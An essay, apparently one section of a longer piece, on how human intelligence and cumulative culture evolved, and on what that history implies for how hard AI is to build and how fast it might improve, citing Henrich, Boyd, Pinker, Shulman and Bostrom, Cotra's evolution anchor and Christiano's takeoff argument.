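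### A large brain was not enough

*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) summarises the archaeological record. Hominins were making stone flakes by 2.5 million years ago and hand axes by 1.8 million years ago. About 200,000 years ago, Neanderthals began shaping a stone core before striking tools from it. Barbed bone points and shell ornaments appear between 90,000 and 65,000 years ago, and needles, drills and many other specialised tools between 45,000 and 35,000 years ago. Farming began only about 11,000 years ago.

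Brains may have improved without growing. In 2018 Simon Neubauer and colleagues found that the human braincase reached its present rounded shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, and better wiring would leave no trace in bone. Such changes could help explain the newer tools, but they do little to explain farming. People had already spread as far as Australia by 45,000 years ago, and long-separated groups began farming independently in the Near East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, all within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age. A warmer, steadier climate and a larger stock of knowledge explain this better than the same mutations spreading on every continent.

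### What toddlers can do that apes can't

If larger brains made humans better at thinking in general, young children should outdo apes at most mental tasks. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts a narrower advantage, because it proposes that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, which children use to acquire everything else their group knows.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested both ideas on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but were years away from school. Each child and ape did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward after someone had moved it. Others were social, such as solving a puzzle after watching a demonstration. The table gives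 the average share of correct answers.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical, overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social, overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' aims and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

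The children did no better than the chimpanzees on physical tasks, although a child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. In a task that required using a stick to pull in a reward, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with only 23% of the children. But the children did far better on social tasks. About two-thirds of that gap comes from learning from a demonstration, which had only three trials, though the children also led on the other two social scales.

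The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and close to adulthood, while the children's brains had years of development left. So the equal physical scores do not show that human adults without culture to learn from would reason no better than chimpanzees. The children also did better at working out where a reward was from a noise or a change in shape, so Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctively human ability might be understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. The apes may also have been at a disadvantage because they had to learn from a different species, but Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks gave no evidence that this matters.

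They suspect that the crucial social skills had not yet evolved in *Homo erectus*, whose brain grew quickly in childhood, as a chimpanzee's does, and whose groups left few signs of cultural differences. If so, selection for those skills became strong only in the last million years or so.

### The cultural niche and the cognitive niche

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson have made the best-known case for culture. In *The cultural niche* (2011), they argue that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in even one of the places where humans live. They ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. Staying alive there takes layered caribou-skin clothing with waterproof seams, a snow house with a sunken entrance, a stone lamp that burns seal fat, a harpoon with a detachable head,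 and knowledge of where seals breathe.

Sir John Franklin's British expedition tested this by accident. Ice trapped its two ships near the island in 1846. The men had a large library, three years' food and about two years to learn, but they all died, mostly from starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the island in 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sleds, and survived two winters. The comparison is not quite fair, because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six. Still, the intelligence of Franklin's men did not make up for their lack of local knowledge.

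On this view, useful techniques can improve even if nobody fully understands them. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer tried to steady his kayak for shooting by attaching a plate like a ship's rudder, but it worked badly. Younger hunters made crude copies and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to work. Hunters refined the device over the next fifty years. In Fiji, pregnant women avoid certain fish that are likely to contain toxins, but they give quite different reasons.

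The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the main role to individual reasoning in *The cognitive niche*, whose title is a phrase coined by the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Most animals and plants protect themselves from being eaten with defences such as speed, armour or poison, which they can improve only over many generations. People who understand causes can invent a trap or a way of removing poison within a lifetime, so their prey can't evolve new defences fast enough. Pinker's example is a Yanomamö armadillo hunt in the Amazon. The hunters smoked out a burrow, sealed the exits that the smoke revealed, and dug several holes without success. Then one of them pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where to dig.

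Pinker thinks that practical knowledge, cooperation and language evolved together, because each made the others more useful. People can share knowledge without losing it, and language makes sharing it easy. He sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role beyond what we ordinarily call history.

Both sides accept that humans are clever and good at learning from others, but they disagree about how much people understand the techniques they use. The armadillo hunt supports Pinker, and the Fijian taboos support Boyd and colleagues. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024) describes laboratory experiments in which solutions improved over successive groups of people who had no accurate idea why the solutions worked, as long as they copied the successful ones. These tasks were much simpler than making a kayak, so the experiments show that people can improve techniques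 without understanding them, but not that most technology arose that way.

Pinker proposes testing his view by checking whether genes that affect intelligence, language or social behaviour show signs of selection in the human lineage. Finding such signs would not settle the dispute, because Boyd and colleagues expect them too. They argue that a growing stock of useful knowledge would favour brains better able to store it. *The origins of human cumulative culture* goes further and argues that humans' advanced mental abilities are mainly a result of selection for passing on culture, not the original cause of culture.

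The two accounts differ about what selection was favouring. According to Pinker, it favoured practical reasoning all along, and people later adapted that ability to science. This fits Yudkowsky's premise of steady selection fairly well, though Pinker also expects the pressure to have risen as knowledge, cooperation and language reinforced one another. According to Boyd and colleagues, the crucial trait was the ability to learn from others, which is of little use until others know something worth learning. Their account is closer to Christiano's view that selection had not been favouring what made humans dominant.

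### Did small populations lose their tools?

If technology depends on shared knowledge, a population that becomes too small should lose some of its technology. Tasmania is the most famous possible example. Rising seas cut it off from Australia about 10,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived, its few thousand people had a much simpler set of tools than mainland Australians. They had stopped making bone tools, for instance.

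In 2004 Henrich proposed a model to explain this. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. Their copies typically fall short by an amount α, but they vary, and β measures how much. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β(ln N + 0.577)

A larger population is more likely to contain someone whose copy is better than the original. Skill therefore improves only if the population, N, exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is eight times β, the threshold is about 1,700 people. Harder skills have a larger α and need more people, so a shrinking population should lose its most complex tools first.

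Critics dispute both the model and the example. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited their environment, so they may have given up some techniques because they no longer needed them. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that such models link population size to complexity only under implausible conditions and don't fit the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. For example, the model assumes that everyone can copy the best practitioner, but people in many small societies learn mainly from their parents. Other comparisons are mixed. Michelle Kline and Boyd found in 2010 that larger island populations in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools, while Mark Collard and colleagues found that hunter-gatherers' tools depended more on how risky their environment was.

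The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a clearer case of losing useful knowledge. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, fish spears and bows but couldn't make them. Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 and taught them how. They adopted all three at once, and their numbers grew, so the tools would have been useful throughout the 40 years they lacked them. This shows that clever people can fail to reinvent something they know to be possible. It does not test Henrich's formula, because the knowledge disappeared in a sudden disaster rather than through generations of imperfect copying.

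### Is human culture the only kind that accumulates?

Many animals have traditions. Researchers had identified 39 in chimpanzees by 1999, including ways of using tools and grooming. The usual view has been that only human culture accumulates. *Cultural Evolution* (2015) counts culture as cumulative when it produces behaviour more complex and better adapted than any individual could devise alone in a lifetime.

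Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues tested part of this in 2024 with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. They gave two groups a box that released peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, held open a drawer and put the ball inside. In three months, none of them worked it out. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and over the next three months 14 others learned how to do it. So chimpanzees can learn from one another a skill they had failed to invent. But people supplied the invention and the chimpanzees did not improve it, so the experiment shows only one part of cumulative culture.

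Improvement over generations doesn't require much intelligence either. Homing pigeons find more efficient routes when experienced birds fly with new partners, who then fly with new partners of their own. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduced this with simulated navigators that had no sophisticated communication or thought.

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman concluded in 2024 that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, not because it accumulates or because people copy accurately. Leafcutter ants farm a fungus, and each new queen takes a piece of it when she leaves her mother's nest. Over millions of years the fungus has changed so much that it depends on the ants, but the ants have not gone on to farm other things or to build machines. Morgan and Feldman argue that animal traditions eventually run out of possible changes, while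 human culture keeps producing new ones. They suggest this is because people can plan and remember long sequences of steps, with smaller goals nested inside larger ones.

If they are right, the argument about culture partly leads back to individual minds, because individual brains handle nested goals. That ability would be more specific than general intelligence, though, and selection might have favoured it for some other reason, such as making tools in several stages.

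### How accurately must people copy?

Even if accurate copying isn't unique to humans, culture may need it in order to build up. Suppose someone teaches a skill to one pupil, who teaches it to one other, and so on, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, show that the chance of the skill surviving t such steps is pᵗ. The expected number of people who ever have it, including the first, is therefore

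1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

The skill lasts for about 10 people at 90% accuracy and about 20 at 95%. Halving the errors doubles the time someone has to improve the skill or combine it with another.

This relationship is smooth, but it can produce a threshold. Suppose that everyone who has a skill has an 8% chance of deriving a new one from it:

| Copying accuracy | People who have the skill before it disappears | New skills derived from it |
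|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 20 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 8 |

At 90% accuracy, each skill produces fewer than one replacement on average, so the stock of skills shrinks. At 95% it produces more than one, so the stock grows. The 8% is invented, and a different figure would move the threshold, but a small improvement in copying can still turn a shrinking culture into a growing one.

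Lewis and Laland ran a more detailed simulation, in which a group starts with two of the ten simple skills that can be invented from scratch. At each step, the group invents another of these, combines two skills it has, modifies one, or loses one. They ran 5,000 steps for many combinations of the probabilities of these four events. Culture built up only when the chance of losing a skill was 0.5 or less, and it became much richer when that chance fell from 0.5 to 0.4. The chance of losing a skill explained 75% of the variation in how rich the cultures became. The chance of combining skills explained 30% when considered alone, and the chance of inventing from scratch made no significant difference.

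The threshold of 0.5 comes mostly from arithmetic. Every step in the main simulation either adds a skill or removes one, so the total tends to grow when losses make up less than half the steps. Lewis and Laland use the loss rate as a stand-in for copying accuracy, so 0.5 doesn't mean that people must copy correctly half the time. In a second version, where the four rates varied independently, loss still mattered most. Their result is good evidence that keeping skills matters more than inventing them from scratch, but it doesn't show where the threshold lies for real animals. Lewis and Laland note that nobody had measured typical copying accuracy in different species.

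Having several teachers can make up for poor copying. Enquist and colleagues show that if each learner tries to copy n different people, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, a skill can persist in a large population when pn is greater than 1. With one teacher, the skill dies out unless copying is perfect or something else helps, such as learners rediscovering it alone. With five teachers, 30% accuracy is enough to keep the skill in about two-thirds of the population. Even humans rarely copy a single teacher with 90% accuracy. A species could therefore cross the threshold by becoming more tolerant of neighbours who watch, without copying any better.

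People can also get better at passing on knowledge and skills accurately without genetic change. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* reports that explicit teaching becomes more common as cultures become more complex. Children in many hunter-gatherer societies learn by watching adults, while compulsory schooling came with industry. So the invention of better teaching methods may have contributed much to the growth of human power in the last few thousand years.

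The threshold could explain a sudden human lead even if copying ability improved slowly, and *Continuing the takeoffs debate* uses this point against Christiano. But the simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* suggests that the threshold may have been hard to reach. Large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying accuracy was above 85% if most individuals already learned from others, but accuracy had to be nearly perfect if most learned alone. Early improvements in copying bring little benefit if nobody nearby knows much, so selection may not favour them.

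### Who gains from teaching?

Selection may also fail to favour culture because, as Christiano points out, human intelligence helps groups enormously, but an individual who passes on knowledge barely benefits. For example, a woman might work out a better way to crack nuts and teach it to 1,000 unrelated people in a much larger population. The effort reduces her expected offspring by 2%, and the skill gives everyone who has it, including her, 1% more. The total gain is ten times one person's usual number of offspring. But she ends up with about 1% fewer expected offspring, so genes that encourage this behaviour will become rarer.

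The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 how helping relatives can change this. A gene for helping spreads if

rB > C

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the one who receives help, and r is their relatedness, which is a half for children and full siblings and an eighth for first cousins. If the woman's pupils include two of her children and two of her siblings, the gain that counts is 4 × 0.5 × 1% = 2%, plus her own 1%. That exceeds the 2% cost, so the gene can spread. Selection still undervalues her teaching, since it responds to a gain of 3% when the total is more than 1,000%.

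Honest communication faces a similar problem. A speaker who falsely warns of a leopard can have the fruit tree to herself. If lying benefits speakers, listeners do better to ignore them, and then speaking has no advantage. The first individual with a mutation for better speech would also have nobody who could understand her. Both problems are smaller among relatives, because a mother loses by misleading her own children, and some of them probably share her mutation. The biologist Kevin Laland has suggested that language began within families for these reasons. Teaching in other animals fits the idea, since it seems to occur mostly among relatives. Meerkats, for instance, bring the group's pups scorpions with the stings removed before giving them live ones.

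But chimpanzees also live with relatives and sometimes help one another, so kinship can't be the whole explanation. One possible difference is that language lets people help each other with less effort. Pinker notes that someone with language can pass on a useful fact in a few seconds. This lowers C, which makes Hamilton's condition easier to meet and also makes it easier for unrelated people to exchange information as favours.

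The incentive to copy creates a different problem. Suppose that the right behaviour is worth 10 units and that working it out alone takes effort equal to 4, leaving 6. Copying avoids that effort, so copiers spread at first. But the environment changes, and the more copiers there are, the more often they copy something out of date. They stop spreading when only 60% of them have the right behaviour, because they too then average 6. The population is then no better off than if nobody had copied. Boyd and colleagues report that realistic degrees of relatedness barely change this result.

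They argue that copying helps a population only if it helps people produce useful knowledge. Copying can do this if people learn for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard, if they improve what they copy, or if they choose successful people to copy. These conditions may be rare. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) proposes that accurate copying needs stricter conditions than social learning in general, which would explain why animals in many species learn from one another but few species accumulate much knowledge.

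### What counts as success?

"Dominant" can mean several things, and humans pulled ahead of other apes in each sense at a different time, or not at all.

| Measure of success | The human record | When humans pulled ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Almost every habitat on land except Antarctica | Mostly in the last 60,000 years |
| Numbers | From a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago to more than 8 billion | Mostly since farming began |
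| Control of the environment | Domesticated species, eradicated smallpox, harnessed nuclear energy | Mostly in the last few centuries |
| Survival time | About 300,000 years | Not yet, since *Homo erectus* lasted well over a million |

Klotz argues that people choose measures that favour humans and that survival time would be fairer. By that standard intelligence has achieved little so far. Horseshoe crabs have existed for 450 million years, 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for about three billion. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small, with flexible diets, and researchers who studied what helped them do not mention intelligence. Klotz also cites a 2016 finding that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. He adds that humans seem to be the only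 species to have created threats to its own existence, such as nuclear weapons.

Some of these comparisons are lopsided. Horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria are large groups of species, most of them extinct, while *Homo sapiens* is one species. Primates, a more comparable group, have lasted at least 55 million years. Klotz also counts humans as negligible by weight, but Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that humans together weigh several times as much as all wild mammals. And no species alive during a past mass extinction could have foreseen it, so those events are weak evidence about intelligence like ours, as Klotz partly concedes.

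His distinction between individuals and species is more useful. Natural selection will favour a large brain that helps its owner survive, even if it makes the whole species more likely to die out. Selection doesn't directly raise a species' numbers, range, power or survival time.

Population growth shows that success in the everyday sense has little to do with selection. If there were 300,000 people 70,000 years ago and 5 million when farming began, the population grew by about 0.12% per generation. The average couple had about 2.002 children who lived to become parents, compared with exactly 2 in a chimpanzee population of constant size. Some people still had many more surviving children than others, so selection could have been strong even though the population barely grew.

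## What does an unaimed process tell us about how hard AI is to build?

If natural selection produced people who can do science, even though it never favoured scientific ability, then engineers who want intelligence and can plan for it have reason to be confident. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this in 1976 by comparing AI with flight. Long before anyone built an aeroplane, birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air could fly, and people and animals likewise show that matter can think. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, without miracles, and if evolution could do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

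In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two ways to argue from evolution that engineers could build AI. The first is that designing a mind can't be extremely hard if a blind process managed it. The second is that engineers could copy the process by running artificial evolution on computers fast enough to search as much as nature did.

### Why lack of aim helps

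Most of evolution's search had nothing to do with intelligence. A large part of it may have gone into the molecules that supply cells with energy, which engineers don't need because they have electricity. Much of the rest went into contests such as the one between immune systems and parasites. Even where intelligence was useful, selection often worked against it, because brains use energy and delay adulthood, and an animal likely to die young gains little from being able to learn. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck with a design that no small change improves.

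Engineers can avoid evolution's waste by rewarding reasoning directly, setting tests of gradually rising difficulty and abandoning approaches that have always failed. So if evolution's wasteful search succeeded, a directed search should need much less effort, and the less evolution was aiming at intelligence, the more effort engineers should save.

Shulman's slide talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* gives examples of things people achieved more easily than evolution could, including supersonic flight and nuclear fission. But evolution has made countless bodies that grow from a single cell, and no engineer has built a machine that does. Shulman and Bostrom therefore argue that the claim that engineers can match evolution in building intelligence needs its own evidence, from the record of AI research. They add that someone optimistic enough about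 engineers doesn't need the argument from evolution, since clever people might solve even problems that blind search could not.

### Would we see a success however rare it was?

The argument also assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins evolved separately. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, so finding it suggests that it isn't. The same reasoning fails for intelligence because of the observation selection effect. We would find human-level intelligence on our own planet even if, as Shulman and Bostrom imagine, it evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

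How much this weakens the argument depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom compare two approaches:

- The self-sampling assumption says that you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. The group might be all humans, or all intelligent beings.
- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is itself evidence for theories on which many observers exist.

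They illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this and wake up in one of the rooms.

| What you know | Self-sampling alone | With self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| You are in a room | Heads and tails are equally likely | Tails is 100 times as likely |
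| Your room number is 10 or lower | Heads is 100 times as likely | Heads and tails are equally likely |

Under self-sampling, you consider the share of people who would be in your position, not how many people there are. Everyone is in a room whichever way the coin lands, so being in one tells you nothing about the coin. But a low room number is certain after heads and has a 1% chance after tails, so seeing one makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under self-indication, you start by favouring tails 100 to 1, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The low room number then cancels this, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

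Suppose you consider two theories equally likely, one in which intelligence evolves on one living planet in ten and another in which it evolves on one in ten billion. Under self-sampling, with intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that we evolved leaves the odds even, because under either theory every intelligent being comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Under self-indication, the easier theory becomes a billion times as likely as the harder one, because it predicts a billion times as many observers. This effect can overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that if other evidence made their one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ theory a trillion trillion times as probable as an easy one, someone who accepted self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the theory is false.

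Self-indication nearly settles a question about biology without biological evidence, which few people would want, and it has other odd results. Anyone who gives the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. The assumption also favours theories on which civilisations are common but never spread visibly through space, rather than theories on which intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence arose quickly everywhere, few observers would, like us, appear late on their planet and see no sign of aliens. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that favouring civilisations that don't spread should lower our confidence in AI powerful enough to travel between the stars, because such an AI would help them spread.

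### What clever animals add

Under self-sampling, the useful evidence is what observers were not bound to find, such as clever animals on other branches of the evolutionary tree. Suppose sonar exists either on every planet with intelligent life or on 1% of them. Finding it here multiplies the odds of the first theory against the second by 100. Similarly, the intelligence of octopuses and crows makes it unlikely that the route from the simplest nervous systems to memory, learning and tool use needed extraordinary luck.

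This only partly rescues the argument, because the ancestor that these animals share with us may, by great luck, have had some obscure feature that later allowed large brains. Eyes, for comparison, evolved many times, but always with the same family of light-sensitive proteins and some of the same controlling genes, which the common ancestor already had. An octopus may also think in a way that could never develop into human-level intelligence, much as a chess program can beat every human player but cannot be extended to other tasks.

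Other animals are no guide to the last stretch, from apes to people, but the timing of human evolution limits how many hard steps it could contain. In Carter's model, if there were four hard steps and the last was the appearance of humans, the other three were equally likely to have happened at any earlier time. The chance that one of them happened in the past 6 million years is about 0.4%. So there was probably at most one hard step between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and us, though one could be enough to make human-level intelligence very rare.

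Luck early in the history of life matters less for AI, because engineers don't have to invent complex cells and can examine the nervous systems that evolution produced. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-indication assumption strongly supports the feasibility argument and that the self-sampling assumption gives it perhaps moderate support. That seems right, but the moderate support comes from the intelligence of octopuses and crows and from the dates of evolutionary events. Hardly any of it comes from the fact that evolution produced us, which is where Moravec and Chalmers started.

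### Evolution's computation as a ceiling

If luck played little part, engineers with no better method could in principle build AI by repeating evolution's search. They should therefore need at most roughly as much computation as took place in all the nervous systems that led to humans.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, was trying to predict when developers could afford to train a "transformative" AI (the TAI of the title), meaning one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report measures computation in floating-point operations, each of which is a single sum such as an addition or a multiplication. The estimate multiplies three rough numbers:

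| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Time since the first neurons | about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds |
| Animals alive at any moment | about 10²¹ |
| Operations per second in an average animal | about 10⁴ |
| Total | 10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ operations |

The average animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm with several thousand connections between its neurons. Today's 7 or 8 billion people, at perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second each, do nearly as much computing as all the nematodes. But people have existed for only a tiny part of the 600 million years, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed similar throughout.

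Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons instead. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, then multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating one neuron takes from about one operation per second, in models that treat groups of neurons together, to about 10¹⁰ in very detailed models. They concluded that a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to repeat a billion years of evolution in one year.

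That is a speed, so to compare it with Cotra's total we multiply by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, which gives 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. The low end looks like a mistake, because the figures they list give 10³⁴ operations per second, not 10³¹. With that correction, the range starts at 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, just above Cotra's estimate. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 ran at 10¹⁶ operations per second, and they judged that another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

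### What lowers the ceiling and what raises it

Evolution's lack of aim lowers the upper limit on the computation needed to build AI, but nobody knows by how much. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding evolution's waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Applying those savings to their own range of estimates leaves anywhere from 3 × 10¹³ operations, which a laptop can do in about a minute, to 3 × 10⁴⁶. That range is too wide to support a forecast by itself.

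Cotra mentions two ways a search could use less computation than evolution did. Animal populations were as large as their habitats allowed, which was probably far larger than an efficient search needs, and survival is a noisy test of ability, since clever animals often die by accident. The report also gives evidence that engineers were already doing better than evolution. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II* at a professional level, took about 10²³ operations. At 10²⁵ operations per second, evolution used that many every hundredth of a second.

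Luck has the opposite effect. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* describes evolution as a search that runs on many planets at once and succeeds on only a few. ("Anthropic" here refers to observation selection effects.) If so, one planet's computation understates the size of the search. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) summarises the forecaster Ege Erdil's estimate that correcting for this adds between zero and six orders of magnitude to Cotra's 10⁴¹. Erdil drew on a model by Robin Hanson in which a civilisation that expands through space arises on only about one planet in 10²⁰.

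The chance of completing n hard steps grows with the nth power of the time available, so searching for longer on one planet helps far more than searching on more planets. Odds of one in 10²⁰ therefore don't add 20 orders of magnitude to the search needed. With six hard steps, a single planet would need only about 2,200 times as long to make up for those odds, because 2,200⁶ is about 10²⁰. With three, it would need about 5 million times as long. If everything that matters for intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years, as Erdil suggests it may have, there was probably no hard step in that period, and no adjustment would be needed.

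Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that Cotra counted the animals' neurons but left out the computation needed to simulate their surroundings, which could add many orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that running the video game *Minecraft* for as long as evolution took would need about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, and a model of the Earth's atmosphere about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible beside Cotra's 10⁴¹. But one *Minecraft* world couldn't hold 10²¹ worms, and giving each animal its own world would take about 5 × 10⁴⁸ operations. Simulating every atom would take at least 10⁶⁰.

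Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the environment has to be realistic, since one designed to reward reasoning should work better than a copy of nature. If they are right, Sempere's objection applies to a faithful replay of evolution but not to the method of producing a mind that needs the least computation. The ceiling is meant to be an upper limit on what that method needs.

### How the ceiling has aged

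Cotra thought there was about a 90% chance that 10⁴¹ operations or fewer would be enough with the methods of 2020. Cotra gave the evolution estimate only a tenth of the weight in the forecast and put most of the rest on lower estimates based on the human brain. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing and AI, the forecast had a median date of 2052. In 2022 the group noted that PaLM, then Google's largest language model, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly 17 orders of magnitude below the evolution estimate.

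The largest training runs are still far below Cotra's ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, cites Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and that the largest training runs have grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year. GPT-4 reportedly finished training in August 2022. If growth has continued at that pace, the largest runs at the end of 2026 took about 10²⁸ operations, one ten-trillionth of the ceiling.

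The ceiling assumed 2020 methods, so a fair comparison has to allow for improvements since then. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms make each operation about three times as productive every year. Over six years that is a factor of about 700, so 10²⁸ operations now do the work of nearly 10³¹ in 2020. That is still ten orders of magnitude below the ceiling, but only about one below Cotra's lowest estimate for a brain-sized network, which centred on 10³².

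Models have become very capable with this tiny fraction of evolution's computation. GPT-4 did little better than guessing on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Within 18 months, the best models were beating people who had doctorates or were studying for them. By the end of 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

So the ceiling was probably correct but far too high to be useful. The same post attributes the late date in Cotra's forecast mainly to the assumption that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. It also finds that dropping every estimate except the most plausible one, a human brain trained on tasks lasting hours to days, hardly changes the result. Evolution's total therefore had little effect on the forecast even in 2020, and today's models are much better evidence of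 whether engineers can build general intelligence at an affordable price. The models' success doesn't show that a replay of evolution would have worked, because they learned largely from human writing, which exists only because evolution had already produced people.

### Room above the human level

Evolution's lack of aim may be better evidence about how capable AI can become than about whether engineers can build it. MIRI argues that much greater intelligence than ours should be possible, because our brains were never optimised for science. Nick Bostrom makes a related argument in *Superintelligence* that we are probably close to the least intelligent species capable of building a technological civilisation, because we began building one about as soon as any species could.

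MacAskill and Moorhouse give more specific reasons to think brains are far from the limit. Brains cannot use some efficient methods, such as weight sharing, which lets a network reuse the connections that spot an edge in one part of an image across the rest of it. Brains also seem badly undertrained. If the best balance between a network's size and its training data is the same for brains as for AI, a human brain would need about 10,000 times as much experience as a lifetime provides to make full use of its size. They add that exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times as productive as their peers, although human brains differ only modestly in size.

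AI could also become much more efficient at learning before it matched the brain. By the age of about 30, a person's brain has done roughly 10²⁴ operations. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected GPT-6, then unreleased, to need about 10²⁹ to train, which would make it 100,000 times less efficient even if it were as capable as a person. They think algorithms have room to improve by that factor and more.

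The figure of 10,000 is the weakest part of this, because it relies on a rule found in artificial networks also applying to brains. The general claim doesn't depend on that figure. Computers passed the best human players at chess, another skill that selection never favoured, and nothing suggests that people are nearer the limit in mathematics or physics than they are in chess.

A more serious objection is that science may not speed up much even if minds improve enormously. Research also needs experiments, and many of them must wait for the results of earlier ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly assume that a 1% increase in research effort speeds up progress by about 0.75%, however much effort there already is. On that basis, raising effort ten-million-fold over a decade would bring more than 300 years of progress at today's rate. But they acknowledge a harsher model, which they credit to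 Phil Trammell. In it, the rate of progress g depends on research effort S as

g = θ ln S

where θ is a constant. If 1% more effort raises g by 0.75% today, ln S must now be 4/3. Multiplying S by ten million adds 16.1 to ln S, so g becomes about 13 times as large, and growth in productivity rises from 1.5% a year to just under 20%. That is barely more than the tenfold speed-up they predict, and it leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. They concede that their case is no longer clear under these assumptions.

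One reply is that AI could design far better experiments, replace some of them with simulations and make up for slow progress in some fields with rapid progress in others. This is convincing for mathematics and computer science, where most of the work is thinking, but much less so for medicine, where researchers have to wait to see whether patients in a drug trial get better or worse.

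## Does the jump from apes to humans predict a jump in AI?

The forecast that AI will improve suddenly depends on the assumption that natural selection favoured intelligence at a fairly steady strength. If selection began to favour the important abilities only late, that change might explain the sudden human lead. Engineers who aim at those abilities from the start might then see no such leap.

### The changing-selection-pressures argument

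Christiano made this reply in *Takeoff speeds*, published on 24 February 2018. AI Impacts opened a collection of arguments for sudden progress the same day, and Grace (2018) remarked in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that Christiano had had basically the same idea at the same time. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo quoted the reply at length and gave it a name in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

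Christiano argues that a chimpanzee's daily tasks have little to do with designing technology, doing science or accumulating shared knowledge. There must be some overlap, or selection would never have produced humans. But he thinks the overlap is small enough that we should not be surprised if a few simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at all three.

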